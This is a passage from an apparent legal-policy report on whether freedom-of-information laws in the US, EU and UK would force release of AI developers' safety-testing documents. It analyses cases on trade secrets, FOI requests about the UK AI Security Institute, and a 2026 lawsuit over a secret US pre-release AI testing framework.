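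An AI developer could use this reasoning to protect a description of how it trains safeguards into a model. It could even argue that some of its own test results are trade secrets, if it used them to decide what to change during training. A table of the finished model's scores looks more like the airbag data.

Mehta also held that the documents were confidential commercial information. Tyson had limited them to a small number of staff and to consultants who had signed confidentiality agreements. The group objected that Tyson had borrowed from published methods, but Mehta found that Tyson had adapted them and kept the result secret. That finding would help AI developers whose safeguards build on published research. Mehta also did not require a promise of secrecy from the government, because Tyson had submitted the documents voluntarily.

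The service still had to show foreseeable harm. A Tyson executive explained under oath how rivals could use the documents to work out Tyson's production process and launch a similar product without paying for the research. In a separate lawsuit, Tyson had agreed to stop making certain climate claims for five years unless experts substantiated them. Mehta held that this agreement did not remove the harm, since Tyson could still develop a climate-friendly brand.

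The judge did not decide whether disclosure would discourage companies from giving information to the government, so the ruling adds nothing to that argument for CAISI. The ruling also does not cover an agency's own test results, because both disputed documents came from Tyson. Other judges need not follow it, because it is a trial court decision, and the group can appeal.

The group had already seen the full documents in its separate lawsuit against Tyson, but a court order prevented it from keeping them. Someone who sues an AI developer might likewise get to read documents that CAISI could withhold from the public.

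### What drug companies failed to explain

In 2020, the EU's highest court ruled against two drug companies, PTC Therapeutics and MSD Animal Health, because they claimed that their reports were confidential in full without adequately explaining why. Competitors had asked the European Medicines Agency (EMA) for a clinical study report from PTC and toxicology reports on a veterinary medicine from MSD. The EMA, which had already approved both medicines, decided to release the reports with some redactions.

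The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (2020) summarises the judgments. An EU body may presume that a whole category of documents is confidential, but a company cannot force it to, and the body can always examine each document individually, as the EMA had done. Bore's *CJEU rejects presumption of confidentiality of documents* (2020) notes that the judges disagreed with their adviser, Advocate General Hogan.

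The court also held that a company must explain what the data are, what they are for and how release would harm its business. A general warning that rivals might misuse the data is not enough. PTC had not given the EMA such an explanation or identified the sensitive passages before the EMA decided. Witness statements that arrived afterwards could not affect whether the decision was lawful.

The companies also argued that releasing the reports would disrupt the EMA's later decisions on generic copies of the medicines. The court treated those as separate decisions and noted that the original approval process had closed. A developer would have the same difficulty if it asked the EU's AI Office to withhold a report on one model because the office might later examine another.

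These rulings matter most for the AI Office, because the same access regulation applies to it. A developer that marks every page of its safety report "confidential" cannot insist that the office withhold the whole report. It should identify the sensitive passages and explain the harm disclosure would cause before the office decides. American courts can be more forgiving when a requester sues. Tyson's executive filed a second, more detailed statement during the lawsuit, and Mehta accepted that it fixed any vagueness in the first.

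### Pesticide data and the value of a promise

Companies have also argued that their secrets are property, so the government cannot give them away without paying for them. The most important American case involved Monsanto, which had to file test data with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it could sell a pesticide. In 1978 Congress allowed the EPA to release most health, safety and environmental data, even if they contained trade secrets. It also let the EPA use one company's data to assess another company's product, subject to time limits and rules on compensation.

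Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on its data. It argued that the new rules took its property without the "just compensation" that the US Constitution requires. In *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court agreed that the data could be property, because the law of Missouri, Monsanto's home state, treated trade secrets as property. Missouri's definition of a trade secret was much broader than the one courts now use under Exemption 4, and it could cover safety data.

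Whether disclosure amounted to a taking depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto filed the data:

- Before 22 October 1972, the pesticide law made no promise to keep safety data secret, so releasing data from that period would not be a taking.
- From then until 30 September 1978, the law guaranteed secrecy for material that the company had marked as a trade secret, if the EPA agreed. Releasing that material could be a taking.
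- From 1 October 1978, the law warned companies that the EPA could release safety data. Monsanto had accepted those terms if it still chose to file.

The Court held that the Trade Secrets Act was not a promise to companies. Justice O'Connor disagreed because she thought the Act's criminal penalties gave Monsanto at least as much reason to expect secrecy as the 1972 guarantee did.

If Congress has authorised a disclosure for a public purpose, a company cannot block it by proving that it is a taking. The company has to sue for compensation afterwards. Compensation is a poor remedy for an AI developer that mainly wants to keep a method from rivals.

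The case would rarely help a developer if CAISI released something that the US Act already required it to release, because the developer knew about the Act when it shared the material. A developer that shared secrets under a cooperative research agreement would have a stronger claim, because the law protects those secrets much as the pesticide law did between 1972 and 1978. If Congress later opened those files to the public, the developer could plausibly claim compensation.

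A promise in an ordinary testing agreement is less certain to have the same effect. The Court referred to the lack of an "express promise" before 1972, but for later data it relied on a guarantee in a statute. In any case, the argument concerns the developer's own secrets, so it would not easily extend to scores that CAISI had produced.

### Business secrets as property in English law

In 2006 Nottinghamshire County Council signed a long-term contract with the waste company Veolia that included plans for an incinerator. Shlomo Dowen, a local resident in a group opposing the incinerator, later asked to inspect the contract and its invoices. He relied on the Audit Commission Act 1998, which let local people examine a council's accounts and had no express exception for business secrets. The High Court ruled in his favour, and the council let him see the payment terms and invoices.

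Veolia appealed, mainly to protect its financial model and profit margin, which Dowen now wanted as well. In *Veolia ES Nottinghamshire Ltd v Nottinghamshire County Council & Ors* (2010), Lord Justice Rix held that valuable commercial secrets can be "possessions" under the European Convention on Human Rights, so a council has to justify disclosing them even if the 1998 Act doesn't mention them. He reasoned that if companies lost their secrets by doing business with public bodies, the public would suffer too.

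He would have preferred a simple rule, but concluded that officials had to weigh the private and public interests in each case. He saw no justification for giving Dowen the financial model and profit margin for unrestricted use. He let the release of the payment terms stand because Dowen already had them and Veolia had said it could accept that.

The court also said that people who saw confidential information should be allowed to use it only for the audit, according to The Construction Index's *PFI contract information was confidential*. The UK Act does not allow such a restriction, because it treats every release as a release to the public.

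*Veolia* adds only a little to a developer's protection under the UK Act, which already has exemptions for confidential information and commercial harm. The ruling could help most in protecting an access agreement. Section 41 rarely covers negotiated contract terms, but Veolia's profit margin was also part of a contract, so a developer could cite the ruling when AISI weighed the public interest under section 43. The ruling would matter more if Parliament gave people a new right to inspect AISI's files without mentioning trade secrets, because a court would probably read some protection for them into the law.

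A document that contains protected secrets may still have to be released in part. Dowen and his group had also made a freedom of information request, which led to a dispute over leases for the incinerator site. In February 2011 a tribunal applied section 43 and ordered the council to release everything except certain marked passages. The landowner, UK Coal, wanted to withhold more. In *Ruling on an Application for Permission to Appeal*, Judge Callender Smith (2011) allowed the company to appeal and suspended the order in the meantime.

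The tribunal considered UK Coal's interests even though nobody had mentioned them during the Information Commissioner's investigation. In the EU cases, by contrast, the courts had given no weight to the drug companies' late evidence.

### How far AI testing resembles these cases

The hearing-aid makers are a closer match for AI developers than the drug and pesticide companies are, because they chose to take part in government testing. Tyson is also a closer match, because it could have sold beef without seeking a climate-friendly label.

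Croake was not persuaded by the risk that manufacturers would refuse to take part, partly because the VA could have bought the samples for less than $100,000. CAISI can pay for access to a model already on sale, but it cannot buy one the developer has not released. Losing cooperation is therefore a more serious risk for pre-release testing than it was for hearing aids, although CAISI would still need evidence of that risk. But Croake's main finding about Exemption 4 depended on who had produced the data, and a developer's freedom to refuse testing doesn't change who produced it.

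His reasoning about trade secrets is harder to apply to an unreleased model. He thought the scores were not secret because other laboratories could test the same hearing aids. Nobody outside the company can test an unreleased model unless the developer gives them access, though his argument would work after the model's launch.

Croake released the detailed hearing-aid measurements and withheld the overall scores, because the scores might mislead buyers. For AI, it will often be safer to release the overall scores and withhold the detailed records. An overall score on a hacking test gives an attacker little help, but the detailed record may show exactly which instructions defeated the model's safeguards.

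None of these six cases involved information that could help someone carry out an attack, so they offer little guidance on how to weigh that danger. *Soucie* suggests that if no exemption applied, an American judge could not withhold such information merely because it was dangerous.

Drug and pesticide companies also have protection that AI developers lack. EU law limits how soon makers of generic drugs can rely on the original company's data, even if the EMA has released that data. The 1978 US pesticide law gave companies ten years of exclusive use of data on new active ingredients. It also barred the EPA from giving data to representatives of foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the owner's consent.

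These protections work largely because a rival needs a regulator's approval before it can sell a competing product. An AI developer that reads a description of a competitor's safeguards can copy the method without such approval, subject to any patents. AI developers therefore have a stronger claim of commercial harm than PTC had, provided they identify the passages a rival could use.

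## British requests about AI firms and how they were decided

Nobody seems to have tested these arguments on AISI's files yet. DSIT's published responses and the ICO's published decisions don't appear to include any request for AISI's test results, its access agreements or the documents that companies give it. Someone may still have asked, because departments publish only some of their responses and the ICO doesn't review a refusal unless the requester complains. A refusal could also easily have gone unnoticed on WhatDoTheyKnow, a website that sends requests and publishes the replies.

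The nearest cases concern the government's own AI tools, ministers' meetings with technology companies and a report on election disinformation.

### What DSIT released about AISI

The AISI requests that DSIT answered were about events and people. When a requester asked about AISI's San Francisco conference, DSIT first described the kinds of guests it wanted but withheld their names as personal data. The requester wrote back the next day to ask for the organisations instead. Nine days later DSIT listed more than 40, including the research groups Apollo Research and Epoch AI, the American nuclear regulator and the US AI Safety Institute.

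Another requester asked for Matt Clifford's declarations of interest, including any for his role at AISI. Clifford led a government review of AI policy. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published his declaration and released his appointment letter, but withheld personal details such as the value of his shareholdings. In another response, DSIT disclosed that it had spent £27.7 million on the 2023 AI Safety Summit, without claiming any exemption.

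No AI developer had much reason to object to any of this, so these responses provide little evidence of how AISI would treat a company's secrets.

### Agreements with AI companies

In September 2025 someone asked the Department for Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) for full copies of its contracts, access agreements and memorandums of understanding with 14 named companies and organisations, including two Anthropic companies. DCMS's *FOI2025/08916* (2025) records that the department refused because finding everything would cost more than £600, and that it suggested asking about two or three suppliers instead. The department didn't get as far as considering confidentiality, and it didn't say whether it had any agreement with Anthropic.

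A request to the Cabinet Office for AISI's access agreement with one developer would be much harder to refuse on cost grounds. When estimating the cost, officials can count the time spent finding and extracting information, but not the time spent deciding what to black out.

Requests for large sets of records are easier to refuse. In February 2025 DSIT turned down a request for a minister's full ChatGPT history because extracting it would take too long. AISI's session records could raise the same problem, though less so if AISI keeps them in one searchable system.

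The consultancy Valliance got a direct answer to a narrower question, about trials under the memorandum of understanding that the government had signed with OpenAI. More than seven months after the signing, DSIT replied that it had not undertaken any, according to UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU*. The answer covered only trials under that memorandum, so AISI may have tested OpenAI's models under another arrangement.

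### Evaluations of AI tools

The decision closest to a dispute over AISI's results came in June 2026. Someone had asked the Home Office about its evaluation of pilot tests of AI tools for processing asylum applications. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), the ICO decided that the department could withhold the information under section 41, which covers confidential information received from outsiders, and section 35, which covers the development of government policy. Section 35 has a public interest test but doesn't require proof of harm.

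The public already had the main findings of what appear to be the same pilots. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two tools, one that summarises interview transcripts and one that finds and summarises policy information about other countries. According to Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, a minister later told Parliament that specialists had found 9% of the interview summaries inaccurate or incomplete and removed them from the pilot. The minister also said that 23% of the people who used the remaining summaries were not fully confident in them.

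AISI could end up in a similar position if it published a model's overall scores and withheld the detailed records. The asylum decision gives less support for withholding the scores themselves, because the ICO's summary doesn't identify who supplied the confidential information. The case therefore doesn't establish that section 41 can cover results the government produces itself.

Section 35 might now be more useful to AISI. The July 2026 reorganisation moved both AISI and AI strategy to the Cabinet Office, so AISI's testers now work in the department that develops the policy. A report advising ministers that they needed new rules for AI models would fit section 35 well. A routine test of one chatbot would fit less well unless officials were using it to develop a policy. Once ministers have made a policy decision, the section no longer covers the statistics that informed the decision, which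 might include a table of test scores.

The Home Office also used section 35 to withhold its data protection impact assessments for a facial matching project, after a requester asked for all of them. These assessments identify a plan's privacy risks and how the organisation will reduce them. The ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2025) records that the public interest favoured withholding them. They resemble a developer's safety assessment in some ways, but the Home Office was assessing its own project, and withholding a developer's document would depend more on sections 41 and 43.

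### Meetings with technology companies

In September 2024 someone asked DSIT for records of ministers' meetings with Amazon about an £8 billion investment by Amazon Web Services, its cloud computing business. A month later DSIT released part of the information, including a readout of one meeting. The requester complained about what was withheld. In December 2025 the ICO allowed DSIT to withhold the rest under section 36, which covers harm to the conduct of public affairs, and section 43 (ICO, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT)*, 2025).

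The complaint seems to have arisen from that first request. If so, the requester waited more than 14 months for a decision. A developer could launch a model and replace it in that time, which gives a rival another reason to make a new request after the launch.

The Treasury received a similar request about the same investment. It released more information at the internal review and again during the ICO's investigation. The ICO's *HM Treasury* (2026) records that the Treasury could rely on section 35 for information it still withheld. Section 36 applies only to information that section 35 doesn't cover, so the two departments used different exemptions for records of meetings about the same investment. AISI's notes of a meeting with a developer could fall under either section, depending on how closely the meeting was connected with policy.

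A case about Anduril, an American company that makes autonomous weapons, offers developers some comfort. The request covered a minister's correspondence with Anduril and two meetings about defence, and the business department released redacted records. In *Department for Business & Trade (DBT)* (2025), the ICO accepted the department's use of sections 41 and 43, which protect companies, but upheld the complaint about section 35, which the department had cited to protect the operation of a minister's office.

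### A report that DSIT first withheld in full

The ICO's *Decision notice* (2025) on a national security case gives much more detail. In January 2025 someone asked for reports from one week in June 2024 about that year's general election. Crisp Thinking, a contractor for DSIT's online disinformation team, had written them. The requester also asked how many times the team had referred possible breaches of social media companies' rules to those companies that month.

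DSIT had already deleted all but one of the reports under its retention policy. It withheld the remaining report under section 24 (national security), saying it couldn't redact the sensitive parts without compromising national security. It said the team had made 180 referrals in 2024, but it withheld the June figure, arguing that detailed numbers could reveal the government's priorities to hostile states.

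In October 2025, during the ICO's investigation, DSIT released a redacted version of the report and the June figure, which was ten. The ICO read the full report and allowed the remaining redactions. DSIT had given some of its reasons in confidence, and the ICO left them out of its decision, so the requester could not answer them.

A complaint to the ICO might likewise lead AISI to release a redacted version of a test report it had first withheld in full. Asking early would also help if AISI deletes old test records under a similar policy.

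### Lists and refusals to confirm or deny

In September 2025 the ICO ordered the Department for Work and Pensions to release a list of its AI tools. The department had relied on section 22, the exemption for information intended for future publication, because it planned to publish details of the tools on a government website about the algorithms that public bodies use. The ICO rejected that claim and gave the department 30 days to release everything on the list that it had not already published, according to the ICO's *Department for Work and Pensions (DWP)* (2025).

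A list of the models AISI has tested would resemble the Department for Work and Pensions' list of its own tools, but it could be more sensitive because it might reveal that a company had an unreleased model. AISI could avoid much of that problem by listing only models already on sale, although a developer might still object if it had never said that AISI tested them.

*Elsbury v Information Commissioner* (2025) concerned a request to the tax authority, HMRC, about the use of generative AI on claims for research and development tax relief. HMRC refused to say whether it held the information, arguing that an answer could harm tax collection, and the ICO agreed.

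The First-tier Tribunal considered HMRC's fears speculative and gave considerable weight to Elsbury's arguments that taxpayers needed to know about AI in such decisions and that HMRC's secrecy was discouraging genuine claims. Taxpayers had become suspicious partly because they received letters with American spellings and inconsistent reasoning. The tribunal ordered HMRC to say within 35 working days, subject to any appeal, whether it held the information, according to SCL's *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative AI tools*. HMRC could then release the information or cite another exemption.

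A rival could cite *Elsbury* if AISI refused to say whether it had tested a particular model. If the developer had not announced the model, AISI would have a stronger argument than HMRC had, because confirming the test would reveal a specific commercial secret. The public interest in disclosure would also be weaker, because HMRC's use of AI could affect people's tax bills, whereas the rival would mainly want to learn about a competitor. *Elsbury* would be more useful to someone asking about a model that millions of people already use.

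### What the cases have in common

| Request | What the requester got | What the authority could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Guests at AISI's conference | More than 40 organisations | Individuals' names |
| Agreements with 14 companies and organisations | Nothing | Everything, on cost grounds |
| Trials under the OpenAI memorandum | Confirmation that there had been none | No exemption reported |
| Evaluation of asylum AI tools | Summary already public | The requested information (sections 35 and 41) |
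| DSIT's meetings with Amazon | Some records | The rest (sections 36 and 43) |
| Election disinformation report | Redacted report and the June figure | Redacted passages (section 24) |
| Work and pensions AI tools | An order to release the list | Entries already published |
| HMRC's use of generative AI | An order to confirm or deny | Not yet decided |

Requesters did better when they asked for a list, a number or a plain statement of whether something had happened than when they asked for evaluations or records of discussions with companies. This gives some support to asking AISI for its standard contract wording or the number of models it has tested before asking for a developer's technical documents.

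There is very little evidence on how requests for dates or agreements would be decided. None of these decisions depended on the date of a test or a product launch. The only request for agreements was refused on cost grounds, so nobody has yet had to decide whether the terms on which a developer gives AISI access are commercially sensitive.

The cases also don't settle the main question about test scores. None of them involved section 22A, the exemption for unfinished research, or a government test of a company's unreleased model. ICO and First-tier Tribunal decisions don't bind later cases. The ICO sees only the disputes that requesters pursue, so its decisions leave out requests that officials granted. These cases are a tiny and unrepresentative share of requests to central government, which have reached record numbers (Markson, 2026, *ICO publishes guidance to help public bodies handle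 AI-generated FOI requests*).

DSIT handled most of the requests closest to AISI's work, but the Cabinet Office now answers for AISI and may take a different approach.

### Asking through Parliament

Members of Parliament can question ministers without using the UK Act. In January 2026, one member asked whether AISI had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, as it had to Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on which models it is testing or can access, because of commercial and security sensitivities. He added that AISI aims to publish results where possible.

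Three months later he was willing to say that AISI had tested over 30 models. The total is much less sensitive than the names because it doesn't identify any company. But some of the names become public anyway. The question itself mentioned AISI's access to Gemini 3, and Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* later covered a developer's reported refusal to give access. Each such disclosure makes it harder for AISI to argue that it must always refuse to confirm or deny.

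A minister who declines to answer a parliamentary question doesn't have to cite an exemption, and the questioner can't complain to the ICO. If someone put the same question to the AI Security Institute (AISI) under the UK Act, officials would have to justify a refusal, and the requester could complain to the ICO. AISI says on its website that it can't release all its results because they often contain sensitive material. That may well be true, but such a general statement would not be enough to refuse a request.

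Parliamentary committees can also question AISI, though the business committee had trouble arranging a meeting. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), complained to AISI's director in September that a July request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. AISI had then proposed a date in the parliamentary recess, when members would be unavailable. Byrne asked AISI to reply by 15 September with a date when Parliament was sitting. He wanted the meeting for an inquiry into AI, business and the workforce, and didn't ask for test results or company documents.

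A committee could ask for those too. It can hear evidence in private, so AISI could explain a dangerous weakness in a model to MPs without making it public. The UK Act doesn't allow that kind of private disclosure. But if ministers refused to hand over documents, the committee would normally need a vote of the whole House of Commons to force them to.

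## The lawsuit over the US framework for testing AI models before release

In September 2026 Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that campaigns against authoritarian government, sued four US government bodies in federal court to obtain the government's rules for examining AI models before their release. In October the government said it had found 30 matching records and would not release any of them.

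*Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director* is about government rules and companies' customer lists. It doesn't involve test results, so even a complete victory for Protect Democracy wouldn't give a rival developer the table of scores in the example file. But the government is relying on Exemptions 1, 3, 4 and 5, the four that matter most for CAISI.

### What the executive order set up

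President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It gave federal agencies 60 days to devise a classified method for deciding which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models", and to produce a voluntary framework for developers of those models.

Under the framework, a developer can give the government up to 30 days with a covered model before anyone else outside the company gets it. Selected organisations, called "trusted partners", can then use the model before the public does. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that developers and agencies can choose these partners together, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

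Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* reports that the order states it creates no licensing requirement, and that the 30-day period replaced an earlier plan for 90 days. It warns that developers may still feel they have to take part, because refusing could attract national security scrutiny.

On 12 June the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), Mythos 5 was at first restored only to trusted partners whose names were not published. The bureau lifted its controls on both models on 30 June.

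The order also called for a clearinghouse where AI companies and the government could coordinate fixes for software vulnerabilities. The White House announced the clearinghouse, named GOLD EAGLE, on 14 July, but did not say which companies had joined or on what terms.

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline and kept it private. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would learn the details. The day before, an unnamed White House official had told Axios that the government would not "broadcast" documents to everyone just because they were unclassified.

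Some of the framework's contents leaked anyway. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) cites press reports that the framework applies only to closed models whose capabilities could threaten national security. During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment that logs who uses it and limits access even for the developer's own staff. Axios also expected the framework to cover confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure. If it does, the text would show what the government promises developers about their secrets.

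### From the request to the refusal

On 7 August Protect Democracy sent almost identical requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the Bureau of Industry and Security, and the Treasury. Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asked for the framework's text, the terms of participation in GOLD EAGLE, and records showing which companies had joined or been considered for each programme. It also asked what legal authority the government was using for each.

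The group wanted a quick answer. The US Act gives a request priority if the requester's main activity is informing the public and the public urgently needs to know about something the government is doing. The agency has ten calendar days to decide whether to expedite the request.

ONCD replied on the tenth day that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Quarterly FOIA Report* (2026) lists 144 backlogged requests, although it received only 13 new ones that quarter. OSTP said the group had to submit its request by another route, so the group sent it again on 25 August. The other two agencies did not respond in time.

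Protect Democracy sued in Washington on 1 September. Its *Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) asked the court to order faster processing while the case continued. It proposed that the agencies finish searching by 15 September and release the records, or justify withholding them, by 30 September.

The group argued that the matter was urgent partly because Congress was debating whether to renew the 2015 cybersecurity law that protects companies sharing information through GOLD EAGLE. A senior official had said the clearinghouse would be "fundamentally challenged" without that law. The group also argued that developers release new models every few weeks, so the records would soon be out of date.

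Protect Democracy's memorandum quotes sworn statements from several people outside the group. Josh Becker, a California state senator, said legislators there could not align their AI bill with a federal framework they weren't allowed to read. Griff Bohm, who invests in companies that check AI systems for safety, said these companies didn't know what standard to build their products to. Arthur Rothrock, who runs a legal software company that lost access to Anthropic's two models in June, said he could not find out whether his competitors were among the trusted partners, who reportedly numbered around a hundred.

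Judges in Washington have sometimes ordered fast disclosure when a public debate was about to end. In 2020, one ordered the government to release records about the census before the count finished. Such an order makes the agency search and respond faster, but the agency can still claim exemptions.

Within two weeks, OSTP released the first records, a set of 132 pages, most of them covered in redactions. The AI critic Marcus (2026) reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the pages showed almost nothing except that Michael Kratsios, who heads OSTP, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

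On 15 September the two sides filed a joint report in which Protect Democracy narrowed its request to:

- the text of the framework;
- records given to AI companies that set out the terms of GOLD EAGLE;
- documents identifying the trusted partners;
- records identifying the legal authority for both programmes.

It no longer asked for every record showing which companies had joined or considered joining. That probably saved the agencies a lot of searching, but the few documents still in dispute were ones the government was determined to withhold.

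On 30 October ONCD answered for all four defendants. It had found 30 records totalling 60 pages, and it withheld them all in full. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the refusal came despite the agreement in September. However, an agency that agrees to search for particular records does not normally give up its right to claim exemptions for them.

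### The 30 records

The letter came with a Vaughn index of the withheld records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the entries.

| Records | Pages | Dates | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July 2026 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May 2026 | 5 |
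| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 1, 3 and 4 |

ONCD also said it could not reasonably separate any part of any record for release. That claim may be hard to defend, because it has to hold for all 60 pages.

### Is the framework really classified?

Exemption 1 protects the framework only if someone with the authority to classify it has done so properly. Protect Democracy argues that the executive order classifies only the benchmarking method. It also cites the official's August remark implying that the framework was unclassified, and the White House's decision to share the framework with companies.

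The order's wording helps Protect Democracy but doesn't settle the matter, because an order that calls one document classified does not prevent an official from classifying another. When the framework was classified could also be important. If it was after 7 August, the government would have to show that it followed the stricter procedure for classifying documents someone has already requested. It would also need to explain what had changed since an official talked about the framework as if it were unclassified.

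Sharing the text with companies doesn't automatically make it public either. The D.C. Circuit held in *Fitzgibbon v. CIA* (1990) that earlier disclosure defeats Exemption 1 only if an official, documented release has made the same specific information public. Neither a private meeting with developers nor a leak to a reporter would meet that test.

The meetings could still weaken the government's claim that disclosure would be dangerous. The letter warns of "grave damage to national security", which is close to the standard for top-secret information. A judge might doubt that warning if the White House gave the same text to company staff who lack security clearances. But Axios reported only that officials went over the framework with companies, so the companies may not have received copies.

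The government's best argument may be for withholding particular passages. If the framework describes the capabilities that make a model "covered", a hostile state might learn what American testers look for. But Protect Democracy said in its complaint that it was not seeking classified benchmarks or thresholds. Officials could black those out and release the rest, such as how a developer applies, what security it must provide and how long a review takes.

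### Can a finished policy be internal advice?

Under Exemption 5, the letter cites privileges for presidential communications, officials' deliberations and lawyers' advice to clients.

The privilege for deliberations fits the framework badly because it protects discussion before a decision, and the White House had announced that the framework was complete. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), the Supreme Court refused to let an agency use Exemption 5 to hide memos that explained its final decisions, because one aim of the US Act is to prevent secret law. A framework that officials use to decide who gets early access to a model looks much more like a final policy than advice.

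The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* lists the "evolving nature" of the framework among the reasons given for secrecy. But agencies often revise their rules, and a rule can be final even if the agency plans to change it. The government was also clearing trusted partners as late as 17 September, which suggests it was already using the framework.

The presidential communications privilege is a more serious obstacle because it can protect final documents as well as drafts. Agencies can use Exemption 5 to withhold the President's confidential communications held in their own files. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, therefore slightly overstated the point when he told The Daily Signal that ONCD and the agencies carrying out the framework do not have executive privilege.

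However, the privilege exists to let the President get candid advice, so a claim of privilege is less convincing when the document tells other people what to do. In *Center for Effective Government v. Department of State* (2013), a judge in Washington ordered the release of an unclassified directive on foreign aid that President Obama had signed. The government had distributed it widely among agencies, so the judge did not accept that it was a confidential presidential communication. Protect Democracy could argue that the framework has been shared even further, with private companies. But another trial judge would not have to follow that decision, and the government would stress its claim that the framework is classified.

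### The weak claim under the cybersecurity law

For Exemption 3, the government relies on the 2015 cybersecurity law, which protects "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" that companies share with the government.

The framework seems to fall outside this protection because it is a government document that officials shared with companies. Even if its rules on secure storage and access logs count as defensive measures, as the government might argue, they would still have come from the government unless officials copied them from a company's submission.

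The trusted partners' names came at least partly from companies, according to the index. But a customer's name doesn't describe a software weakness or a way of fixing one. The government could argue that giving certain organisations early access helps them defend their systems, so the list is part of a defensive measure. That would be a very broad reading of the law, since almost any security-related business arrangement could qualify.

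If a judge accepted it, AI developers could benefit too, by claiming the law's protection for most of what they tell CAISI about a model's risks.

### The draft order

The government has a much stronger case for withholding the draft executive order. The draft is dated nine days before the President signed the final version. In it, ONCD and the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that gives legal advice to the executive branch, discuss legal authority. Exemption 5 regularly covers drafts and legal advice. Anyone could compare the draft with the published order and see which ideas the President had rejected.

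Protect Democracy can still demand more detail about who wrote what, but a judge is unlikely to reject the index merely because it omits some people's roles. The Justice Department's *Government Accountability & Oversight v. SEC* (2025) summarises a Washington judge's ruling that there is no blanket requirement to list the role of everyone mentioned in the withheld records.

Protect Democracy asked for records showing the legal authority for the framework and for GOLD EAGLE. The government found only a draft written before either programme existed, and that fact may be more revealing than the draft itself. The government may have no later legal memo on the subject, or its search may have missed one. The published order is also an obvious place to look for any authority the government claims, although Protect Democracy says in its complaint that the government has not identified a statute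 for either programme.

### The names of trusted partners

The 28 messages, which are emails and one letter from the Commerce Department, tell AI companies which partners may use a covered model before its release. The government says it derived the names from confidential customer lists that companies gave ONCD for national security purposes.

The customer names are the part of the case closest to a trade secrets dispute. A customer list is plainly commercial, most companies keep theirs private, and a competitor could use it to poach customers. It doesn't matter much that officials wrote the messages, because the names in them came from the companies.

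Protect Democracy's best reply is that the messages record the government's choices. If a developer submitted 200 customers and officials cleared 100, the names of those 100 would reveal some of the developer's customers, but also whom the government had favoured. Exemption 4 would probably still protect the names the developer submitted, but it would not protect any that officials added themselves.

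Some names may no longer be secret. If a bank had announced that it was using a model before its release, the developer could hardly claim that its relationship with the bank was confidential. The government should therefore check the names one by one.

It also has to show that disclosure would foreseeably harm the developers. ONCD (2026) states in its annual disclosure report that its response letters confirm it has considered foreseeable harm. A judge will want more, such as the sworn evidence from a company executive in the Tyson ruling reproduced by Law.co. Here a developer could explain how many of the customers its rivals didn't already know about, and what losing them would cost.

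The national security claim may be stronger for some names than for others. Foreign spies could use a list of organisations with access to a powerful unreleased model to decide where to try to steal it. That risk seems much smaller once the model is on sale. The earliest messages date from June, more than four months before the refusal, so some of them may concern models that the public can now use.

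Even if the government can withhold every name, it would still have to release any harmless text it can reasonably separate from the names. The messages might contain standard conditions or explain how a partner qualifies. That information would be more useful to Rothrock than a list of other companies' customers, because his company could use it to apply.

A government win on the names would not do much to protect CAISI's test scores, because CAISI produces those itself.

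### The missing GOLD EAGLE terms

None of the 30 records sets out the terms of participation in GOLD EAGLE. The government may never have written any terms down for companies, or the four defendants may not have them. According to Protect Democracy, the White House and the Treasury launched the clearinghouse with the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon, neither of which the group has sued.

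A requester who thinks an agency missed something can challenge the search. The agency must then show that it looked where such records were likely to be, but it doesn't have to prove that it found everything. Protect Democracy could also send a new request to Homeland Security or the Pentagon. That would be slower, but it might work better than asking a judge to order another search at the Treasury, which doesn't have the document.

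### What could happen next

Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions as of 6 November, and nobody seems to have reported one since. Normally, the government would next defend its index with sworn statements, and Protect Democracy would respond. The judge could also read the records privately, which would be easy because there are only 60 pages.

The judge can rule differently on different records. On the evidence so far, the draft order and many of the partners' names are likely to stay secret. The ruling on the framework is harder to predict. If the framework is properly classified, Exemption 1 could protect it even if the claims under Exemptions 3 and 5 fail. If it isn't, the government will struggle to justify keeping the rules from the public when companies can read them.

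The four defendants have not invoked Exemption 4 for the framework, so they are not claiming that its seven pages contain companies' trade secrets. That could help someone who wants CAISI's access agreement with a developer, though terms the government negotiates with one company are harder to obtain than rules it writes for every company.

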